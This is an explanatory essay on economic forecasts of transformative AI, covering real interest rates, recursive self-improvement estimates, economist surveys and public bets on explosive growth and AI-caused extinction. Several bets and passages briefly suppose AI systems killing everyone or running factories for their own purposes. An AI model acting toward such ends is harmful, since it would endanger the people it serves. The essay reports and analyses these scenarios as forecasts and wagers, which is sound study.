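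Chow and colleagues built a model that accounted for uncertainty about transformative AI. They used a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that implied about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause human extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model gave a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world without transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points. The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so they concluded that markets were firmly rejecting the shortest timelines.

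The thirty-year real rate has risen by about one percentage point since then, to near 2.5% at the end of 2024, and it stayed around that level through 2025. The rise does not clearly show that investors have started to take AGI seriously, though it is close to the 1.1 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds in the model. The rate had climbed by two points in 2022 alone, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and Chow and colleagues blamed inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Large government deficits have pushed rates up since. Borrowing for data centres can also raise them, even if no lender expects growth of 30%.

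Cowen's joking "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and colleagues mentioned it but thought it didn't apply to their work, because they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and so didn't have to guess what inflation people expected.

A more serious problem is that investors who expect AGI may be unable to profit from that belief. If interest rates rise by three points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 60% of its value, and anyone who has bet against it makes a lot of money. But if AGI arrives suddenly, by the time the bet pays off the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. An investor can borrow and spend more in the meantime, but one person's spending doesn't move the bond market. The market argument is therefore good evidence against a transformation that most investors would see coming,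 but much weaker evidence against the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky fears. It also can't confirm Cowen's own forecast of half a point of extra growth, because by the formula that would raise interest rates by only about half a point, which is too little to notice among their other movements.

### If better AI removes the bottlenecks

Cowen's ninth and last point was that his argument doesn't depend on pessimism about AI models. A few weeks earlier, after the Patel interview came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had written that he could make sense of Cowen's forecast only if AI didn't get much better than it already was.

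Cowen later claimed that o3 was AGI, so it is hard to argue that he underrates the models. His view of what intelligence can do is more open to criticism. When Patel asked what would happen to growth if the world's labour force doubled, Cowen wasn't sure it would make a noticeable difference. Mowshowitz and others find that implausible, because more workers can build power stations and staff hospitals as well as think. If AI could run robots and design faster drug trials, it would add to the scarce inputs as well as to the supply of intelligence. Cowen replied in July 2025 that capable robots were still far off, so his case also depends on a forecast about technology.

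The most ambitious form of the objection is a version of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that AI can speed up its own improvement. Even if bottlenecks absorb most of each improvement, the improvements could come so fast that growth takes off anyway. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studied when this would happen. In one simulation, they fully automated software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, which in practice means the model broke down because growth was so fast. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as machines take over new tasks quickly enough, which Cowen doubts they will.

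One of them, Basil Halperin, also co-wrote the interest-rate argument, so he has helped make the case for both sides.

### Whether AI research is feeding on itself yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

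They multiplied three quantities. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when companies put more effort into research. They set it at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much better models get when algorithms improve. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. The third, and least certain, is how much an extra point adds to the research effort. Progress feeds on itself if the product of the three is greater than 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

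Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% a point, compounded. An average of 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

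Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would average about 4% per point. But an average over eighteen months can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If Claude had been no help for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

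Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic compared the choices that its researchers and its models made at decision points in AI research. Its 2025 models chose better than the researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. But better algorithms may only help when companies train larger models, and automated researchers need computing power for their experiments. Local opposition in America also led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cowen had told Patel that opposition would grow once AI began to change how the world looks.

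Two of the paper's authors called the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even that acceleration might not refute Cowen. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely soon, because computers can quickly check whether code runs or a proof works. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics while hospitals and schools changed slowly. Cowen similarly conceded to Hellermark that the revolution had already arrived in coding, but said nobody knew how much progress in coding would help everything else.

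### How typical Cowen is

Cowen's forecast is close to what most economists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with partners including researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

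The economists gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can finish programming tasks that take a person five days and run a laboratory with some supervision. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all factory work and housework faster than people. They therefore saw a 61% chance of at least moderate progress, but expected growth of only about 2.5% a year.

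The typical AI expert also expected 2.5%. The working paper with the same title, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares this with the usual government and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the next several years and 1.7% for the long run. The difference of 0.5 to 0.8 points looks very close to Cowen's number. But the economists also allowed for trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration, so the difference isn't a pure estimate of AI's effect and may understate the growth they expected from AI.

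Business leaders expect something similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

In the rapid scenario, the typical economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050 and a labour force participation rate of 55%, down from 62.6%, and attributed only about half of that fall to AI. Individual economists gave wide ranges for growth, with 1% at the low end and 7% at the high end. The United States last averaged more than 3.5% growth over ten years between 1992 and 2001, so the typical economist thinks that machines able to do nearly all factory work and run companies would return growth to roughly its 1990s rate.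 The economists may expect people to take more than twenty years to adopt such machines, or they may have found the scenario hard to imagine and stayed close to familiar numbers, much as AI researchers may have done when AI Impacts asked them about automating every occupation.

In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), Cowen called the survey the best set of estimates available and predicted that it would remain so for some time. He highlighted the finding that only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between the scenarios for how capable AI will be. Nearly all of the rest came from disagreement and uncertainty about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy.

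## Bets against explosive growth and extinction

Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth would take decades to confirm, but growth of 15% or 30% a year, which some AI researchers think possible, would be obvious almost immediately. Several sceptics have bet against growth that fast. A few have also bet that AI won't kill everyone, which takes more planning because a sceptic who lost would be dead and unable to pay.

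The implied probabilities in the table make no allowance for interest or unpaid debts.

| Agreed | Parties (sceptic first) | Stakes | The sceptic loses if | Deadline | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Caplan pays $100 at once and later gets back $200 | AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 | 50% |
| Mid-2023 | Sanders and Barnett | $4,000 to $1,000, in index-fund shares | World output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% | 1 January 2043 | 20% |
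| July 2023 | Caplan and Barnett | $2,000 to $500, in index-fund shares | World output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% | 1 January 2043 | 20% |
| 2024 | Grilo and Colbourn | Grilo pays €10,000 at once and later gets back €20,000 | AI kills everyone | End of 2027 | 50% |
| 2024 or 2025 | Caplan and Karnofsky | $5,000 to $1,000 | World output is at least four times, or at most half, that of 2024 | End of 2044 | 16.7% |
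| February 2026 (offer only) | deBoer and Alexander | $5,000, apparently at even odds | The US economy breaks any of 17 limits | 14 February 2029 | 50% |
| April 2026 | Caplan and Colbourn | Caplan pays $250 at once and later gets back $500 | AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 | 50% |
| August 2026 | Moll and Ho; MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | $240,000 to $60,000 | US output per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | 20% |

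### World output by 2043 and 2044

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months, compared with 23 years at 3%, which is close to its usual rate.

Barnett used the same threshold in his bet with Ted Sanders, whose joint paper with Ari Allyn-Feuer gave transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance. Sanders also loses if world primary energy use jumps by 30%. That condition would catch some growth that official statistics might miss, since machines need power even if nobody sells what they make. If Sanders also put his chance of losing the bet at 0.4%, he would expect to gain about $980 of the $1,000 he can win.

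Caplan then took a smaller bet against Barnett without the energy condition, even though he already expected to lose their bet on his exams. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he argued that any technology faces hundreds of bottlenecks in a real economy, and that the political ones are the worst. Barnett argues that factories can make computers much faster than people can raise children, and that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the number of AI workers could grow very quickly while each one also got better at the job.

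Caplan asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. The bet requires growth of only 30%, so he made Barnett's task look harder than it is. One of his readers suggested that countries with strict regulators would lose out to countries with lenient ones. That could happen eventually, but it wouldn't win Barnett the bet quickly, because a country with a fifth of the world's output would have to grow by 150% in a year to raise world output by 30% on its own.

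By September 2025, 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) had collectively given Caplan an 85% chance of winning. That leaves Barnett a 15% chance, below the 20% he needs to break even.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse. His bet with Caplan covers both possibilities. World output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. If output grew at 3% a year until 2040, four years of about 26% growth could still bring it to the target. Karnofsky could therefore win even if no year met Barnett's condition.

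Karnofsky also wins if world output halves. Neither condition has to be caused by AI, so he could win because of a nuclear war. Still, he believes his side of the bet would have lost in every previous twenty-year period in history.

Caplan judges the bet, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output crossed either line in any one year, even if official figures show otherwise. Caplan has promised to count "weird" production, such as factories that AIs run in outer space for their own purposes. These terms protect Karnofsky if official statistics fail to capture real growth, but he has to trust Caplan to rule against his own interest.

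### The August 2026 bet

Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, proposed the largest of these bets on X on 14 August 2026, and the parties agreed on terms within two days. He belongs to a newer group of economists, outside Hanson's circle, who study AGI as an economic problem. Patel interviewed two others in *What remains scarce after AGI?*: Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI. Not everyone in the group is sceptical. Trammell thinks the biggest economic transformation of all time is probably close.

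*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) summarises the terms of three separate bets, each at 4 to 1. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, bet $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Moll proposed the bet, but Ho put up five sixths of the sceptics' money.

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter that ended a year or more earlier. If *y*<sub>*Q*</sub> is real GDP per person in quarter *Q*, the condition is

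*y*<sub>*Q*</sub> ≥ 1.15 × max(*y*<sub>*s*</sub> for all *s* ≤ *Q* − 4).

When the economy is growing steadily, the peak is the figure from a year before, and the condition means growth of 15% in a year. The rule matters after a recession. If output per person falls from 100 to 88 and then recovers to 104 within a year, it has grown by 18% but is only 4% above the old peak, so it doesn't count. Similarly, during the recovery from the pandemic, American output per person in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year earlier, but only slightly higher than at the end of 2019.

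Another clause counts only human beings as people. Without it, output per "person" could fall during an enormous boom if statisticians ever added AI systems to the population.

The bet ends as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If no quarter has qualified by the time the bureau publishes its first figure for the end of 2033, Moll and Ho win.

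### How fast 15% is

Growth is now far below the threshold. Real GDP per person was 1.8% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to *Real gross domestic product per capita* (FRED, 2026), the St. Louis Federal Reserve's page for the series the bet uses. *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025) puts the average since 1947 at 1.96% a year. The 1960s were the best decade, at 2.96%.

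The fastest growth on record came in 1942, during the Second World War, when real total output rose 18.9%, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which gives annual rates since 1930. Part of that rise came from population growth. In current dollars, total output rose 28.8% that year, according to FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI, current dollars* (2026), while output per person rose 27%, from $969 to $1,231, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita* (2026). The population therefore grew by about 1.4%, and real output per person by about 17%, which would have been enough to win the bet.

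Growth since then has not come close. In the quarterly series, which begins in 1947, the fastest year of growth outside the pandemic recovery was probably the year ending in late 1950, early in the Korean War, at roughly 11 or 12%. Part of that growth was recovery from the 1949 recession.

So the American economy has grown this fast before, but only when the government put a partly idle workforce to work making weapons. GDP can also soar without people living better, as it did in 1942, when the government rationed petrol and sugar. The same could happen in an AI boom if most of the extra output were chips, power stations and robots used to build more of the same.

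Some people in the industry do talk about growth near the threshold. Dario Amodei has predicted American growth of 10–15% a year, according to The Korea Times, though most of that range would still lose MacAskill the bet. In October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark presented an extreme scenario in which AI does nearly all knowledge work by 2030. The company says it isn't a prediction. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that annual growth reaches 15% in this scenario. If the population grew by half a percent, exactly 15% would mean 14.4% per person, and MacAskill would narrowly lose. But the article also says that the economy would double about every four and a half years, which implies growth of nearly 17%, and he would win comfortably.

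In the Korea Times article, the Oxford researcher argues that such growth is an illusion. AI could help manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20% of the economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20%. This argument concerns how far output can rise, but the bet depends on how quickly it rises. A 20% rise spread over ten years is 1.8% a year. If it came in a single year, Moll and Ho would lose. The sceptic therefore also needs Cowen's argument that people adopt technology slowly.

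Most forecasters expect growth much lower than 15% even if AI improves rapidly. Klement notes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that only AI industry specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected growth above 4% in the rapid scenario. Alex Tabarrok, known for calling a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

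### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet with a much broader test, in which all seventeen conditions have to hold. DeBoer thinks people have lost their minds about AI. He chose economic statistics because nobody can define AGI precisely enough for a bet.

Like the limits on unemployment and participation, several others are loose. According to the list on Manifold, total output can end up between 30% lower and 35% higher, the S&P 500 can lose 60% or more than triple, and employment in business and professional services can fall by a third. Growth of 10% a year for three years would stay within the limit on output.

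A bet that requires seventeen conditions to hold can be risky even if each is easy to meet. If each had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the others, all seventeen would hold only about 60% of the time.

The economist Arnold Kling gave deBoer the same chance. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling thought it was rash to include the condition that no "occupational category" tracked by the Bureau of Labor Statistics will lose half of its jobs. The bureau sorts jobs into about 22 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, some of them tiny. If each of 830 occupations had a one in a thousand chance of halving within three years for any reason, the chance that at least one did would be 56%. For 22 major groups it would be about 2%. One trader suggested interpreters and translators as a likely candidate. By April, traders on Manifold gave this condition a 71% chance of holding, the lowest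 of any condition. The limit on productivity growth, at 8% in any year or 20% over the three years, was next at 78%.

DeBoer defended his limits in a reply to Kling. Some people had called his 18% unemployment limit too generous, but the pandemic, which had nothing to do with AI, had pushed the rate to about 15%. He had found it hard to choose limits that such a disaster wouldn't break.

Kling gave deBoer better than even odds of winning but disagreed with him about AI. He expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six to eight years, and said that in that case "skepticism is the wrong place to stand." A deBoer win in 2029 would therefore give Kling no reason to change his mind.

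Alexander also thought three years was too short. He expected AGI in the early 2030s, with a few more years before such large economic effects, and offered deBoer the same bet for 2036, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). In June, Alexander guessed in *My AI Opinions* that AI would take about ten years to spread through the economy, half as long as personal computers took. AGI in 2032 would then not have spread fully until about 2042, so even 2036 might be too early for him, though he would need only one of the bet's limits to be broken to win. He added that AI might spread faster than this, because a firm that adopts computers has to hire people to install and maintain them, while AGI could do that work itself.

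### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan, the sceptic, paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if AI killed nearly everyone.

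Suppose Caplan could otherwise have invested the $100 for thirteen years at a real return of *r*. If *p* is the chance of extinction, he breaks even when

200(1 − *p*) = 100(1 + *r*)<sup>13</sup>.

If the $100 would otherwise have earned nothing, *p* is 50%. At a real return of 3%, it would have grown to about $147. Caplan then needs a 73% chance of getting his $200 to break even, so the implied probability of extinction is about 27%.

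| Real return on other investments | Yudkowsky bet (13 years) | Caplan's Colbourn bet (3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

Over the bet's thirteen years, the choice of interest rate matters more than either man's beliefs about AI. Caplan made a similar point in 2017, when he described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

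Yudkowsky made the bet partly as a joke, so we also can't conclude from it that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 27%. He explained in the same comments that he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong opinion.

Greg Colbourn supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In 2024 he made a bet with Vasco Grilo, who had become sceptical of work on extinction risks and wanted more money to go to animal welfare. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organization he chooses, twice as much, plus inflation. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn's median date for human extinction was slightly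 after the deadline, which made the bet close to fair by his own estimate.

Readers of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) told Colbourn he had made a bad deal. One said it would be cheaper to borrow the €10,000 and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and thought PauseAI could do more with €10,000 in 2024 than with twice that in 2028. But his main reason for betting was to show how seriously he took the danger. Another reader objected that people who accept a loss for publicity make all such bets less informative.

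In April 2026 Colbourn accepted $250 from Caplan on Yudkowsky's terms. If the world survives and Colbourn pays, Caplan will earn a real return of about 21% a year. Caplan wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had never met an AI doomer borrowing heavily to enjoy his final years, and he saw this as a sign that doomers don't take their own view seriously.

When people who worry about AI don't borrow heavily, it usually isn't a sign that they doubt their own warnings. Suppose someone gives extinction a 20% chance within four years and can borrow at a real rate of 5%. For each dollar he borrows, he will owe $1.22 if the world survives. He thinks that has an 80% chance of happening, so he expects to repay 97 cents on average. His expected gain is three cents, and he will be in debt in every future where he still needs money. Heavy borrowing makes sense for someone who is nearly certain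 of extinction, but few people who worry about AI are.

Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* reports a different answer to the same challenge, which is that people who believed in AI bought Nvidia shares and got rich. That was a good bet on AI becoming valuable, but we can infer little from it about extinction, because investors would not be alive to collect any gains.

These bets, which resolve in 2030, can't hurt Caplan's public betting record, because he loses only if humanity goes extinct, and then nobody could record the loss.

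### What the winner's money is worth

Someone who wins a bet on explosive growth will be alive to collect, but may not need the money. Caplan and Barnett fixed their stakes in shares of an S&P 500 fund because $2,000 in cash would be a "trivial sum" by 2043 if Barnett were right. This changes the odds in dollars. If the index triples by 2043 without explosive growth and rises tenfold with it, Caplan will either win $1,500 or lose $20,000. He then breaks even at about a 7% probability of explosive growth instead of 20%.

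But a dollar also matters less to a richer person. If Caplan keeps all his savings in the same index, the 2023 price of the shares determines what fraction of his savings he is risking, however high the index goes. If he cares about percentage changes in his wealth, the implied probability is still roughly 20%.

The payout of the August 2026 bet is adjusted only for consumer prices. If incomes had doubled by the time MacAskill won, and an extra dollar was worth half as much to him as now, his $40,000 would be worth only as much to him as $20,000 is today. He would then need about a 33% chance of winning to break even. The effect should be smaller in practice, because the bet pays after the first qualifying quarter. If incomes were only 15% higher by then, he would need about a 22% chance.

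GDP per person is an average, though, and a bettor's own income might not follow it. If machines took over many jobs, someone who lived on a salary could become poorer in a year of 15% growth and be very glad of the winnings. MacAskill's winnings will go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, but such a charity may have little time left to use the money once AI has raised growth to 15%.

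### Bets that nobody pays

When Caplan announced his bet with Yudkowsky, Ted Sanders commented that the most important question was whether both sides would remember to settle in 2030. Hanson had the same problem with his missing counterparty. If Caplan thinks Yudkowsky or his heirs are 90% likely to pay if the world survives, the probability of extinction implied by the bet falls from 27% to 18%, assuming a 3% return.

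The risk of not being paid is also related to the subject of the bet, because someone who grows more certain that the world will end has less reason to save for a debt due in 2030. One of Grilo's readers thought an altruist in that position should spend everything on preventing the disaster. Colbourn replied that people breaking promises for short-term gain had got the world into this mess, and that he valued his reputation more than the money.

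Grilo had calculated that his investments might earn 5% a year after inflation, so €10,000 would be worth about €12,000 by the time Colbourn had to pay. He would come out ahead if he expected Colbourn to pay at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected about 90%.

A third party could hold the money as a safeguard, but that would defeat the purpose of paying a pessimist in advance. Colbourn would have to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, leaving him with less to spend before the world ended than if he had never bet. He considered using his house as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

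The August 2026 bet doesn't have this difficulty, since nobody pays until the result is known. A third party could have held all $300,000, but the bettors chose to rely on their reputations. Reputation is probably enough to secure MacAskill's $10,000, but Ho would have to find $200,000, adjusted for inflation, while the economy was changing faster than anyone alive had seen.

### What losing at 20% means

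A bet with a sharp threshold can reward the person whose forecast was less accurate. Caplan once bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won because Britain left 31 days after the deadline. If American output per person grew by 14% in each of the next seven years, it would reach two and a half times its current level, and Moll and Ho would still win. Even one year of 8% growth would count heavily against Cowen's forecast, but it would not make Moll lose his bet.

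GDP may also be a poor measure of what the two sides disagree about. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that countries with higher GDP are usually better places to live, but argues that this doesn't hold when comparing possible futures with different technologies. He thinks that if someone phoned from 2046 to say which of two futures had happened, we should often hope to hear it was the one with slower growth. So AI could change people's lives enormously without MacAskill winning his bet.

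Even if the threshold and the measure were perfect, one result wouldn't settle the argument. Suppose MacAskill gives a year of 15% growth a 30% chance, and Moll gives it 5%. MacAskill expects to gain $5,000 on average (0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000) and Moll expects to gain $7,500 (0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000), so both have good reason to bet. But MacAskill also gives himself a 70% chance of losing, so if he loses, he can correctly say that this was the most likely outcome all along.

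The bet can provide much stronger evidence against the sceptics than for them. A reader who starts out equally confident in both estimates should lower their confidence in MacAskill's from 50% to about 42% if growth stays normal (0.70 / 1.65), but raise it to about 86% if growth reaches 15% (0.30 / 0.35).

Barnett's bets with Sanders and Caplan both depend on the same figure for world output, so he will probably win or lose them together. Two wins for the sceptics in 2043 would therefore be hardly any more evidence than one.
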